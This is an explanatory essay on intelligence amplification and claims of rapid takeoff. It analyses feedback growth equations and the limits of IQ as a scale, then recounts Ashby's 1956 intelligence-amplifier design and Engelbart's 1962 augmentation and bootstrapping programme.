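# Intelligence amplification and transhumanist accounts of superintelligence

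## What intelligence amplification is, and what a claim of rapid takeoff has to show

Intelligence amplification (IA) means using machines, methods or biology to raise the problem-solving power of humans, or of humans together with their tools. The idea took shape in the cybernetics of the 1950s. Since then, engineers, science-fiction writers and transhumanists have proposed many ways of doing it, from interactive computers to genetic enhancement. Some of them also claimed that more intelligent minds would be better at raising intelligence, so each gain would lead to the next one sooner, until minds far beyond human ones existed. IA could work without accelerating in this way, so the claim that it works and the claim that it accelerates need different evidence.

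### From a notebook to a machine working alone

Doing a long calculation in a notebook is a modest form of intelligence amplification. The person's brain is the same, but the paper holds the intermediate results, so she can finish problems too long to work out in her head.

A computer can take over some of a person's choosing. Krippendorff, in *Intelligence Amplification*, an entry on the cybernetics website Principia Cybernetica, illustrates this with a chess program. If the programmer lists every good move in advance, the program can be no better than its designer. If the program works out alternatives for itself, remembers what succeeded and decides faster and better than the programmer could, it exceeds the programmer's own ability to choose. The human still supplies the machine and the criterion for a good move, but need not know all the moves the program can choose from.

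A genetically enhanced person carries the improvement in her own body and needs no tool. This case is the closest to transhumanism, the movement that holds that humans may and should use technology to go beyond their biological limits, including limits on intelligence. Transhumanism is a view about what people ought to do, so someone can oppose genetic enhancement while thinking it would work, or favour it while expecting only modest results.

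A machine working alone, with nobody choosing its steps, is artificial intelligence (AI) as opposed to intelligence amplification (IA). The distinction is less firm than it sounds, since a chess program can count as either, depending on whether one considers the programmer part of the system. Current AI research is also hard to classify. According to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, the AI company Anthropic reports that AI systems completed 26% of its research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision. One could describe the company as a group of people with very good computers, or as machines that have begun to work alone.

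In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". This definition specifies a level of ability and leaves the implementation open. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level ability to superintelligence, and its speed is what matters. An intelligence explosion, a term the statistician I. J. Good introduced in 1965, is a runaway takeoff in which intelligent machines design still more intelligent ones.

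### Feedback and the growth equation

Suppose for the moment that one could put a number, I, on intelligence. A simple equation for a mind that helps to improve itself is

dI/dt = c × Iᵏ

The left side is the gain per year. The constant c sets the pace at the start, and the feedback exponent k expresses how strongly present ability speeds up further improvement. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes equations of this form as a common approach in recent work on self-improving AI, though he writes r for the exponent. Economists build richer versions out of research labour and computing power. The simple one is enough to show why feedback and takeoff are different things. Start every case at I = 1 with c = 0.02 a year, so that ability at first grows by 2% a year:

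| k | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Shape of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 years | 100 years | 200 years | straight line |
| 0.5 | about 41 years | about 59 years | about 83 years | between a straight line and an exponential |
| 1 | about 35 years | about 35 years | about 35 years | exponential |
| 2 | 25 years | 12.5 years | 6.25 years | infinite at year 50 |

With k = 0, ability has no influence on progress, and every year adds the same 0.02. In the row for k = 0.5, a mind four times as able improves twice as fast. This is positive feedback, but each doubling still takes longer than the one before because it requires a larger gain in ability. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same point about AI research: a feedback loop in which better systems speed up research does not by itself show how fast overall progress will be.

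At k = 1, every doubling of ability takes the same time, because the pace doubles along with the amount of ability to be gained. At k = 2, doubling the ability quadruples the pace, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. The times (25 years, 12.5, 6.25 and so on) add up to 50 years, at which point ability becomes infinite. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. He reads the date as a limit on the model, since something that the equation leaves out must take over before then. The value of k also makes a large difference to how long finite increases take. A thousandfold increase takes about 3,060 years with k = 0.5, about 345 years with k = 1, and slightly less than 50 with k = 2.

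A takeoff can also be fast without a high exponent, if c is large. With k = 1 and c = 1, ability doubles about every eight months, which is fast even though it never reaches infinity in finite time. Definitions of an intelligence explosion differ on whether such growth counts. Chan and colleagues include any dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reserve the phrase for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. In Ord's example, AI makes research ten times faster, so each year brings a decade's progress, but the basic shape of the curve doesn't change. That would meet Chan and colleagues' definition but not the stricter one. Anyone who predicts a rapid takeoff therefore has to argue either that c will jump by a large amount or that k will stay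 above 1 long enough to matter, and evidence for one claim doesn't support the other.

### Level effects and growth effects

Growth economists distinguish a level effect, which raises output once, from a growth effect, which raises the rate at which output keeps rising. If k = 1, a drug that raised everyone's ability by 20%, from I = 1 to I = 1.2, without changing c or k would have a level effect. Ability would grow at 2% a year with or without the drug, so the world with the drug would stay 20% ahead, a lead equal to about nine years of progress.

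A different drug might do nothing on the first day but raise c from 0.02 to 0.024, which shortens the doubling time from about 35 years to about 29. This drug overtakes the first one after about 46 years, and its lead keeps widening.

The kind of effect a one-off gain has depends on k. With k = 0.5, the 20% lead from the first drug shrinks to about 10% over a century. With k = 2, the same drug has a growth effect, raising the growth rate immediately from 2% to 2.4% a year, and infinity arrives in about year 42 instead of year 50. So a trial proving that a treatment makes people 20% more able would do little to settle whether takeoff will happen.

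### Why IQ does not fit the equation

The phrase "20% more able" makes sense only if intelligence comes in amounts that can be multiplied, and much of the debate relies on the same assumption. The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the singularity hypothesis, describes it as a forecast of machines "orders of magnitude more intelligent than their human creators". IQ can't be used to check such a statement, although it is the obvious scale to try.

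The earliest IQ scores were quotients. *Agreement between clinicians' and care givers' assessment of intelligence in Nigerian children* recounts that the German psychologist William Stern proposed in 1912 to divide a child's mental age by the child's actual age, so a six-year-old who performed like an average nine-year-old would score 150. Designers of later tests instead compare each person with a norm group and fit the scores to a bell curve with an average of 100 and, usually, a standard deviation of 15.

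IQ scores cannot be compared as ratios the way horsepower can, where a 200-horsepower engine does twice the work per second of a 100-horsepower engine. Haier (2014), in *Increased intelligence is a myth (so far)*, points out that a score of 130 places someone in the top 2% of the population but does not make that person 30% smarter than someone who scores 100. He adds that a rise from 100 to 103 is not the same change as a rise from 133 to 136. Haier still calls IQ an interval scale, where equal differences mean equal amounts, but his own example fits the stricter view in *A Misuse of IQ Scores* better, that the scores are at best a ranking. Alfred Binet, who built the first intelligence scale, seems to have held a similar view. Michell (2012), in *Alfred Binet and the Concept of Heterogeneous Orders*, draws attention to a neglected comment in which Binet claimed that his scale only classified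 people and did not measure intelligence.

IQ scores can also hide growth in a whole population's ability, because test designers must update the norm group from time to time as average performance drifts. If a whole population became twice as good at solving problems, the quantity in the growth equation would double, but the population's average IQ would still be 100 after the next update.

Using the equation therefore requires an added assumption. One option is to replace the test score with a measure of an actual amount, such as the time a person needs for a standard task. Haier cites the psychologist Arthur Jensen's proposal to measure mental speed in milliseconds. Another option is to assume that every 15 points of IQ multiply a scientist's output by some factor. The argument then depends mostly on that factor, which needs its own evidence.

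Even with a proper scale, k depends on which scale is chosen. If I grows exponentially (k = 1), its logarithm grows linearly (k = 0). Ord's example is computer chess, where progress has been roughly linear in Elo points (the standard rating) and exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. When k = 2, I becomes infinite in year 50, but 1 − 1/I rises by a steady 0.02 a year and reaches its ceiling of 1 in that year. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) gives the reverse example, an imagined chess program that improves evenly towards perfect play. A change of scale sends its score to infinity, although the program itself does nothing remarkable.

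Ord offers a partial remedy, which is to ask whether a quantity goes to infinity. If a measure grows without bound, its logarithm does too, so the answer is the same for both. The remedy fails when one measure has a ceiling and the other does not. For example, when a machine's accuracy reaches 100%, the average time between its errors becomes infinite. A value of k is therefore meaningful only alongside the scale used to estimate it.

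### Four questions for any proposal

A proposal for raising intelligence becomes an argument for takeoff once it specifies what it amplifies, what feeds back into further amplification, how long each cycle takes, and what limits the process.

Making minds faster, making more of them and making them think better are different kinds of amplification. The computer scientist Toby Walsh, as summarised in the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), objects that a dog will never beat a decent human at chess, however fast it thinks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) makes a similar objection about numbers. A model that simply adds up research labour implies that a large enough crowd of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, one of the field's leading researchers, which the paper finds implausible. These objections show that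 a forecast of more thinking per year does not automatically imply better thinking. Even so, a mind of human quality that ran a hundred times faster would get through a great deal of research, and Hutter grants that more time to think about the same information should improve decisions, up to a point.

Feedback requires each gain to improve the work that produces the next one. The woman with the notebook keeps better accounts, but that doesn't improve the notebook. A genetically enhanced person adds little to the loop unless she works in genetics or a field that contributes to it. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the strength of such a loop by multiplying the strengths of its links. If 1% more ability yields 0.5% more research, and 1% more research yields 0.5% more ability, then a 1% gain in ability leads to only a further 0.25%.

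The equation above assumes that every gain feeds back at once, so it understates how much the length of a cycle matters. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, illustrates the effect of timing with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, though he says that minds need not resemble uranium. Each neutron in the reactor led on average to 1.0006 new ones. (Yudkowsky calls this number k, but it is a multiplication factor, not an exponent.) Because a small share of the neutrons emerged after a delay, the reaction doubled every two minutes. Without the delay, it would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same multiplication factor.

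Human generations are a much longer delay. Suppose k = 2, the explosive case, and improvements arrive only every 25 years, when a new cohort of enhanced people has grown up and started work. By year 50, the continuous equation has reached infinity, but ability here is only about 2.6 times its starting level. It reaches 6 times that level in year 75 and about 24 times in year 100, which would still be an enormous change. Ord proves that growth cannot become infinite in finite time, however large the improvement per cycle, if the time around the loop (he calls it the generation time) cannot fall below some minimum. Hutter thinks physical and biological limits probably rule out a singularity by drugs or genetic engineering. He gives no argument, but the length of a human generation is a reasonable one.

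Chan and colleagues list four frictions that slow the process in the case of AI. Each advance tends to require more research than the last. Experiments need computing power, and training needs data. Some tasks are hard to automate. Some steps take a long time no matter who runs them, such as training runs that can last three months or more. Any of these can become a bottleneck, which limits the whole process however fast the other steps become. In the genetic case, the bottlenecks are pregnancy and childhood.

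Bottlenecks also mean that k need not stay constant. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up one component of its own training until that component has little room left to improve. For example, code that already runs at 50% of its possible efficiency can at most double in efficiency. During the spurt, progress would look like the start of a runaway. Ord gives the example of a capability measure that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If this pattern continued indefinitely, growth would be faster than any exponential but would never reach infinity. He accepts an exponent above 1, measured over some period, as limited evidence for an explosion, but would also want to know how the exponent is changing and how short the cycle can get.

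## Ashby's intelligence amplifier, 1956

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby wanted a machine that could solve problems too hard for the people who built it. He mainly had social and economic problems in mind, because he thought civilization had grown beyond anyone's understanding. In *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*, Ashby (1956) argued that engineers could start building such a machine at once. The magazine *TIME* compared the machine to the engine of a bulldozer, which amplifies the driver's muscles. The engineer Douglas Engelbart later took up Ashby's term for his own work on computers.

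Ashby wrote that people facing a hard problem first look for a Napoleon or an Archimedes. He thought this would help little, since intelligence tests found few people with an IQ over 150 and nobody over 200. He concluded that the human intellect has limits, just as muscles do. The absence of scores above 200 is weak evidence for this, because on the usual bell curve for IQ, fewer than one person in 70 billion would score that high, whatever the human brain is capable of. But Ashby's case for a machine doesn't really depend on a fixed limit, since it is enough that very able people are rare and hard to produce.

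Ashby also thought that breeding abler people was the wrong approach, a view that conflicts with later proposals to select embryos for intelligence. He supposed that the Romans sometimes considered breeding stronger slaves, but physical power increased greatly only when people learned to use the power in nature, as James Watt did with steam. A modern workman's muscles supply about a tenth of a horsepower, and he has ten thousand times as much, a thousand horsepower, at his command. With an amplifier of the same ratio, a person with an IQ of 100 would have an IQ of a million. An entry in Ashby's private journal is titled "Million I.Q. engine". The million is best taken as a figure of speech, since IQ points can't be multiplied like this, and the theory behind the amplifier uses bits instead.

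### Intelligence as selection

Ashby first separated having ideas from choosing among them. A child doodling with 50 letters and signs might by luck write cos²x + sin²x = 1, which is 13 symbols long. Ashby calculated that if the left and right turns of the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air are read as a code, they spell out this equation more than a hundred thousand times a second. The child is not a mathematician, because he will write cos²x + sin²x = 2 just as readily. As training makes him more selective, he stops writing the wrong versions and so produces less. Ashby thought people were wrong to admire geniuses for having new ideas, which are easy to produce, rather than for how well they sort them.

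Intelligence tests also require selection. A tester shows a child a model car, a dog and a shoe, covers the dog, and asks what is under the cover. The child has to pick one word out of all the words he knows. In his textbook *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, published the same year, Ashby suggested that intellectual power may be equivalent to "power of appropriate selection".

Selection is naturally measured in bits. Choosing one of two options is a selection of 1 bit, one of four is 2 bits, and one of N is log₂N bits. If intelligence is selection, then anyone who can amplify selection can amplify intelligence.

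Ashby answered the obvious objection that a machine can't do better than its designer because it selects only what the designer made it select. He replied that medieval engineers could have proved in the same way that no machine would ever amplify a man's strength. Yet a stoker keeps a whole factory running by shovelling coal. The work has two stages, lifting the coal and then burning it, and each stage conserves energy. The stoker gets more out than he puts in because his small effort releases energy already in the coal.

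Ashby used a telephone call to illustrate selection in two stages. He needs a plumber and knows only two, Brown and Green. Choosing Green is a 1-bit selection. His secretary then finds Green's number among the 50,000 in the directory, a selection of 15.6 bits, so 1 bit from Ashby has determined 15.6.

The extra selection has to come from somewhere, and here it comes from the directory. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby called this process supplementation and said that the designer is really "robbing" some abundant source. The person using the device can still treat the gain as real. Suppose a water bath needs 100 corrections a day, each a choice between warming and cooling, or 36,500 bits a year. If building a thermostat takes 1,000 bits of selection, the builder has multiplied his selection about 36 times in a year.

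A large amplification in bits doesn't establish a comparable increase in the ability to solve hard problems, though, because bits measure the size of a choice rather than its difficulty. If the directory held 500,000 numbers, the secretary would make an 18.9-bit selection, but neither she nor Ashby would be more intelligent. The number of bits also depends on which alternatives one counts. In one of his exercises, Ashby asks how much design goes into a penny stamp. The answer is about 50,000 bits if the stamp is treated as 15,000 dots, each at one of ten intensities, but only 1.6 bits if it is treated as the Queen's choice among three submitted drawings.

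### A machine that searches until it can rest

The amplifier connects two systems. X is whatever needs changing, which for an economic problem is the real economy, and S is the solver. One channel carries information from X to S, and another lets S act on X. The builder designs S so that it can come to rest only when the incoming information matches a chosen condition. Until then S keeps disturbing X, if necessary with variations from a random source such as a noisy vacuum tube. The combined system can settle only where both parts are at rest, so any lasting state of X must meet the condition. Ashby called this selection by equilibrium and compared it to giving S a veto.

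The homeostat, which Ashby had already built, works in this way on a small scale. It has four boxes of components, each with a needle, and the boxes act on one another through interconnected feedback loops. The condition is that all four needles stay steady at the centre. If a bystander resets the connections at random and the needles drift off, S switches to new settings until they return. Ashby took about 300,000 combinations of settings from a table of random numbers without working out which would steady the needles. Picking one of them is a selection of about 18 bits, or fewer if many of the combinations would work.

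Ashby proved that if a system of this general design reaches a final state, that state meets the condition. S is built so that it cannot stay as it is while the condition fails, so no state in which the condition fails can last. The theorem does not show that the system ever reaches a final state.

Ashby tended to assume that a system would settle into equilibrium. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Self-Organization* quotes his view that systems in general do this, and that they select in doing so. Discussing Ashby's book *Design for a Brain* in *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, Cosma Shalizi (2025) calls a similar claim an overstatement, because some chaotic systems wander over nearly all their possible states without settling. This matters little for the homeostat, since random trials will eventually find a working combination if there is one, but it is a bigger problem for an economy,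 which keeps changing even when no machine disturbs it and may have no arrangement in which all the conditions hold permanently.

### How long the search would take

Ashby devoted the second half of his paper to the objection that a search sure to succeed is still useless if it takes too long. He began with a chess example in which each side has ten men, each man can move to six squares, and the machine has to consider two moves by each player. He counted 6⁴⁰ possibilities, which would take nearly a billion billion years to check at a million a second. However, his count treats all ten men as moving at once. In chess a player moves one man at a time, so there are about 60 choices a turn and about 13 million sequences. The same machine could check them in 13 seconds.

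The slip illustrates his general answer that such counts are upper bounds and most problems are much smaller than they look. He showed how much the search method matters with another example, a problem with 1,000 components that can each take any of 100 values. The last row here applies the formula from the end of his paper to the same problem.

| Method of search | Trials or questions | Time at one a second |
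|---|---|---|
| Try every combination | 10²⁰⁰⁰ | a number of years with 1,993 digits |
| Settle each component separately | 100,000 | a little over a day |
| Halve the possibilities with each question | about 6,644 | under two hours |

A faster machine barely helps with the first method. Testing a million combinations every microsecond takes only 12 digits off the number of years.

The second method works when the problem gives a separate response for each component. A safe with three dials of 100 numbers each could take a million trials to open, because it stays shut until all three dials are right. If each dial clicked at its correct number, 300 trials would be enough. Ashby called a system reducible if its parts don't affect each other, or if the effects run in only one direction, and he thought reducibility was very common. He wrote in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* that in a wholly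 irreducible world, turning a page might change the lights and start the table moving.

The case for the amplifier depends heavily on whether economies are reducible, and Ashby's remarks point both ways. In the paper he said there was "reason to believe" that many economic variables stay constant for a time, so that a problem breaks up into temporary sub-problems, though he admitted that nobody had explored the question adequately. But in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* he named the human economy as a leading example of a system that defeats the method of varying one factor at a time. His sample questions for the solver include the best ratio of coal to oil, the yearly investment in heavy industry and the gap between skilled and unskilled wages. The right answer to each probably depends on the other two, in which case the solver could not find them separately.

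Other ways of shortening a search don't require separate parts. Any law or fixed relation narrows the possibilities. For example, the four legs of a chair could move in 24 independent ways if they were separate objects, but because they belong to one chair there are only 6. Continuity also helps. If a small change in an aircraft's design makes a small change in its performance, an engineer can move steadily towards the best value without testing everything. Chess lacks this continuity because moving a piece one square can transform a position, so Ashby considered it a misleading test for a mechanical brain. Past experience can shorten a search too. In Ashby's illustration, a person looking for a black square on a board needs about 3.6 trials if the black squares lie at random, and about 2.4 if she knows which patterns to expect.

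Ashby also proposed searching in a model. The astronomers Leverrier and Adams used this method to find Neptune in a few months with pencil and paper, where a search by telescope might have taken a lifetime. For economic problems a model seems almost essential. The "little over a day" in the table assumes one trial a second, but if each trial of a policy on a real economy took a month, 100,000 trials would take more than 8,000 years. A solver that used a model would be only as good as that model. In 1956 Ashby treated models as a way to save time, but he later made a stronger claim. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) offer a proof that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must have the same structure as the system it regulates.

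The paper closes with the lower bound, which applies when every question halves the remaining possibilities. The time then grows only with log N, which is the time needed to write the answer in binary. Ashby showed how powerful halving is with a search for one particular atom among the roughly 10⁷³ in the visible universe. At one question a second, the search takes just over four minutes.

He added "assuming it possible", an important qualification because someone has to be able to say which half the atom is in. Ordinary testing yields far less information. If one candidate in a thousand is right, testing one at random gives about a hundredth of a bit on average, because the answer is nearly always no. Finding out whether the best economic policy lies in a given half of all policies would require solving much of the problem. Ashby claimed only that the upper bound doesn't rule the method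 out, and that the actual time would depend on the particular problem. That is fair, but it falls well short of showing that the amplifier would work on an economy.

### What people have to supply

People still choose the goal. Ashby's example is a society with fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and a minimum family income above £500 a year. The solver stops at the first arrangement that meets these conditions, whatever else it involves. It would accept forced labour if that kept unemployment down, unless someone had excluded it. Ashby seems to have understood this, as one of the aphorisms on his index cards reads, "A computer knows no ethics, only its set goal."

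People also decide what the solver will choose from. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Intelligence* divides intelligence into drawing appropriate distinctions, which is creative, and choosing well among the things distinguished, and says that Ashby dealt largely with the second. His random source partly addresses the first, since it can produce combinations nobody thought of, but somebody had fixed the 50 signs before the child began to doodle. An economist can come up with the idea of unemployment insurance, but a search over coal ratios and wage gaps can't, however long it runs. Her idea could be described as a selection from a much larger set of possible institutions, but only after somebody has described that set.

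Ashby later put more weight on information. In *What is an intelligent machine?*, given at a computer conference in Los Angeles, Ashby (1961) argued that neither a person nor a computer can select better than chance without receiving and processing information. He wrote that machines can be as intelligent as we please, but that neither their intelligence nor ours can exceed the capacity to do this. Roger Conant, who reprinted both papers in *Mechanisms of Intelligence* (1981), writes in his introduction that even a so-called genius cannot escape these laws. The limit could be much higher for a machine than for a person, since a machine could take in far more information. But a machine cut off from new evidence can't keep getting better at choosing just by thinking harder.

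### One amplifier and no series of them

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby came close to describing a chain of amplifiers. Twenty men can't keep 2,000 rooms at a constant temperature and humidity by working the controls themselves, but they may manage it by maintaining air conditioners. A doctor who keeps the men healthy then regulates the rooms at a third level. Ashby wrote that in mammals the genes build simple mechanisms that shape the brain through experience, and the adult brain ends up regulating more than the genes could have specified. More generally, he wrote that one regulator can build another with greater capacity than its own. He then asked whether people could build one with much more than human capacity to deal with the ills of society.

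In each of these cases, the stronger stage does a different job from the one that produced it. The air conditioners don't train better mechanics, and the adult brain doesn't rewrite its genes. Ashby never proposed that the amplifier should design a better amplifier, which would then design another, though his theory doesn't forbid it. A builder could set the machine to come to rest only when it found a solver that beat the present one, and then give the new solver the same task. Each candidate would need a trial on problems hard enough to distinguish it from its predecessor, so the time per trial and the supply of information would still limit the process. Ashby planned to use his machine on unemployment and crime. In the growth equation, a single amplifier used that way raises I once and leaves c and k unchanged.

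## Engelbart's augmentation programme, 1962

Ashby's amplifier would have searched for answers by itself once people had chosen the goal. Around 1960, two American researchers proposed instead that a person and a computer should work through a problem together, passing partial results back and forth. One of them, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, had tried in 1957 to record how he spent his working hours. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), he reported that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by searching for information, plotting graphs and converting data. He once had to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech against background noise. No two measured the noise in the same way, so he spent several hours on calculations to make the results comparable, and then saw what he needed in a few seconds.

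Licklider admitted that one person's diary was an inadequate sample. But if clerical work did take 85% of his time, a computer that did it all instantly would have let him work at most about seven times as fast, because he would still have needed the other 15%. A computer that did the clerical work ten times faster would have made him a little over four times as fast. The limit applies only to the work he was already doing. He also found that he had chosen problems more by whether the clerical work was feasible than by whether he had the intellectual ability to solve them, so a computer might have led him to choose better ones.

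Licklider did not expect the partnership between people and computers to last for ever. To avoid an argument with enthusiasts for artificial intelligence, he conceded that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future, but he foresaw a "fairly long interim" in which people and computers together would make the main intellectual advances. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much thinking of military significance by themselves until 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though Licklider added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500". Karpathy (2023), in *Licklider 1960*, reads this as an argument that intelligence amplification may be a passing stage on the way to full automation, but one long enough to be worth thinking about.

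The other researcher was Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California. His plan was more detailed and included a way for each improvement to help produce the next.

### The person and everything the person works with

In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) set out to make people better at approaching, understanding and solving complex problems, whether those problems last twenty minutes or twenty years. He argued that anyone who functions well in a modern society is already heavily augmented, by four means. Artifacts are physical objects, including those for handling symbols. Language consists of the concepts a person uses to divide up the world and the symbols that stand for them. Methodology consists of the methods and strategies a person uses to organize work. Training gives the person enough skill with the other three to make them useful.

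Engelbart called the system he wanted to improve H-LAM/T, for a Human using Language, Artifacts and Methodology in which he is Trained. A child doing long division uses Arabic numerals (language), pencil and paper (artifacts), a procedure (methodology) and some years of school (training). If Roman numerals replaced the Arabic ones, the procedure and most of the schooling would stop being useful. Because changing one part can make others useless, Engelbart wanted to redesign the whole system at once.

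Engelbart thought that people can only take small mental steps, and that they solve large problems by organizing small steps into larger ones. He called the result a process hierarchy. Writing a memo, for example, consists of planning it, developing the content, composing the text, producing a copy and distributing it. Each of these consists of smaller processes, down to single pencil strokes. Engelbart also counted the "executive" work of deciding which process comes next as a process.

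A change at one level of the hierarchy can alter the others. Engelbart imagined a typewriter with a stylus that could read a line from an old draft and retype it automatically. At first this saves only some typing. But a writer who can rearrange drafts easily can put down thoughts in any order and sort them later. The writer can then manage more complicated arguments and keep files that would previously have taken too much effort. Word processors have since made it ordinary to rearrange drafts easily, but it is much harder to establish whether they have also improved people's arguments.

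Engelbart tested the idea by making a tool worse. He and his colleagues tied a pencil to a brick and timed how long it took to write "Augmentation is fundamentally a matter of organization". *Augmenting Human Intellect* gives these results:

| Writing tool | Time | Speed compared with an ordinary pencil |
|---|---|---|
| Typewriter | 7 seconds | about 3 times as fast |
| Ordinary pencil | 20 seconds | the same |
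| Pencil tied to a brick | 65 seconds | about a third as fast |
| Pencil tied to a brick, writing large | 42 seconds | about half as fast |

Engelbart asked what would have become of a civilization whose lightest writing tool was as clumsy as a brick. He thought it would have kept different records and so developed different forms of commerce and government, and that fewer people would have bothered to work out long arguments.

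The experiment measured how fast an unpractised hand wrote one sentence. The inference about civilization is plausible, but it comes from imagination, and Engelbart claimed only that it gave "a little intuitive substantiation" to his hypothesis that writing tools affect thought. Showing that a worse tool does harm also does not show that a better one helps. The typewriter in the table is about three times as fast as the pencil, but this does not mean that typists think three times as well. In a 1974 passage that the web page *Doug Engelbart* reproduces, the computing pioneer Ted Nelson calls the brick a beautiful example and explains that Engelbart could not yet demonstrate augmentation itself.

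### Whether intelligence is what holds people back

Colleagues joked that Engelbart was looking for an "intelligence amplifier", a term he credited to Ashby. Engelbart at first rejected it because he wanted to match existing human intelligence better to its problems, not to make people more intelligent. He changed his mind after asking where the intelligence in a computer is. A programmer can break a sophisticated program down into simpler statements and then into basic machine commands, and an engineer can continue down to circuits and transistors. No single level contains the intelligence, so he concluded that it comes from the organization of the whole. He thought the same was true of nerve cells in a brain. A person with better tools and methods adds further levels of organization, so the whole system becomes more intelligent while the person's native ability stays the same.

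This view lies behind one of the boldest claims in the report, that a person's effectiveness today has "little likelihood of being intelligence limited". Ashby had thought that the limits of the human intellect made a machine necessary, but Engelbart thought that poor tools and methods stopped people well before they reached those limits. He saw no particular reason not to expect gains comparable to those in personal travel since horses and sailing boats. That is weak support for a large claim, as a jet airliner of 1962 was very roughly fifty times as fast as a horse.

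Licklider's diary gives the claim some support. A drug that doubled the speed of his real thinking, which took up 15% of his recorded time, would have let him finish his work only about 8% faster. Doubling the speed of the clerical part would have made him about 74% faster. On these figures, anyone who wanted more science in 1960 should have worked on computers rather than the brain.

The word "today" matters, however, because once a computer does the clerical work a hundred times faster, real thinking takes up about 95% of the remaining time, and the same drug would nearly double a scientist's output. So the more Engelbart's programme succeeded on existing tasks, the more human intelligence would limit output. He could have answered that better tools also open up new tasks and new ways of thinking, as Licklider's remark about his choice of problems suggests. This reply is reasonable but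 relies on the part of the theory with the least evidence.

### Tools for the people who build tools

Engelbart expected that using computers to aid thought would produce gains that led to further gains, a process he called regeneration. Someone who can handle symbols more easily can form better concepts, and can use them to devise procedures for handling symbols that would earlier have been too complicated to run. Most people who heard about computers aiding thought imagined only what he called a one-pass improvement, in which a better tool helps a person work better but leads to no further gains. His strategy for exploiting regeneration, which he later named bootstrapping, was to pursue the quickest gains first and use them to pursue the next ones.

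Engelbart expected the quickest gains to come from giving one person the minute-by-minute use of a computer with a display screen, along with new working methods suited to it. He chose programmers as the first people to augment. *Augmenting Human Intellect* lists nine reasons, several of them practical. A programmer can solve realistic problems alone, the working material is already in a form that computers can process, and the result can be tested simply by seeing whether the program works. The ninth reason is that the research itself needed a great deal of programming, so anything that helped programmers would speed it up.

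Engelbart wanted to have a group of four to six people develop ways to do their own work better. They would start with simple means of composing and changing text and diagrams, and work up to programming as a whole, focusing on whatever kind of programming their research required. He had earlier favoured controlled experiments with trained subjects, but now preferred rough tools that the group could use immediately. If the gains were not obvious after a year or so, he would make the work more scientific.

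Once the idea had been shown to work, Engelbart planned to divide the work between two groups. One would go on building tools for the researchers, and *Augmenting Human Intellect* describes it as "lifting itself by the bootstraps". The other would turn the results into systems for people outside, again starting with programmers. These users would get a kit for solving problems and another for extending the first, so that they could adapt it to their own work.

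Engelbart thought the first stage could "probably spiral upwards indefinitely", but the speed-up could also level off quickly. Suppose the group needs 12 months to produce each new set of tools: 4 for programming and 8 for deciding what to build, learning to use it and finding out whether it helps. If each set halves the programming time but leaves the other 8 months unchanged, the next cycles take 10 months, then 9, then 8½. No cycle can take less than 8 months, so the group becomes at most one and a half times as fast.

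Engelbart's best reply is that his tools were also meant to help with the other 8 months. His report includes a fictional demonstration, set in a future laboratory, by a researcher called Joe. Joe's computer checks new statements in an argument for inconsistencies and can pick out from a record of the work the steps that contributed most. Tools like these would shorten the planning. Learning is harder to shorten because people have to change their habits each time the tools change. In the story, newcomers acquire a useful set of skills after fifteen hours of training, but Engelbart invented that figure.

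### What the laboratory built

The programme grew quickly at first. SRI had supported it since 1959, and in 1961 an Air Force research office began paying for one person's work. In 1963 the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), where Licklider now ran the computing office, added money for equipment and about five people, and another part of the Air Force paid for two or three more people. NASA also became a sponsor.

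*A Research Center for Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart and English, 1968) describes the group's computer, which by 1968 served twelve display stations at once. Its main memory was slightly less than 200 kilobytes, or about 16 for each station. William English, an engineer, had built the first computer mouse from Engelbart's idea. In December 1968, at the San Francisco conference where he and English presented the paper, Engelbart demonstrated the system to a large audience. He edited text on a screen with a mouse, followed links from one document to another, and worked on a shared document with a colleague in Menlo Park, about 30 miles away, whose face appeared on the screen by video.

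The staff wrote their programs and reports with the system they were building, so the loop did start. It is much less clear that it compounded, with each improvement making the next one faster. Evidence for that would be a team of constant size making comparable improvements in less time, say between 1964 and 1968 and again by 1972. But the team grew from one externally funded person to eight or nine within about two years because sponsors paid for more people, and commercial computers also improved greatly over the decade. The laboratory would therefore have achieved more by 1968 even if its own tools had not sped up its research.

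In the 1970s the laboratory declined. Several of its researchers moved to Xerox's new research centre in Palo Alto, ARPA ended its support, and SRI passed the system to Tymshare, a commercial computing company, late in the decade. The system's design contributed to the decline. Engelbart expected users to put effort into learning it, as people do with a musical instrument, whereas the Xerox researchers wanted machines that a newcomer could use almost immediately. Experienced users of Engelbart's system typed commands on a five-key device with one hand while moving the mouse with the other.

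Thierry Bardini's *Bootstrapping* (2000), the main scholarly history of the project, makes this difference central. In his account, Engelbart wanted people and computers to change together, so he tried to develop a new kind of user as well as a new machine. Personal computer makers adopted many of his devices but designed them for users as they already were. The article *Douglas Carl Engelbart* similarly concludes that the computer industry mostly ignored his vision while spending twenty years unknowingly implementing ideas he had first shown in the 1960s.

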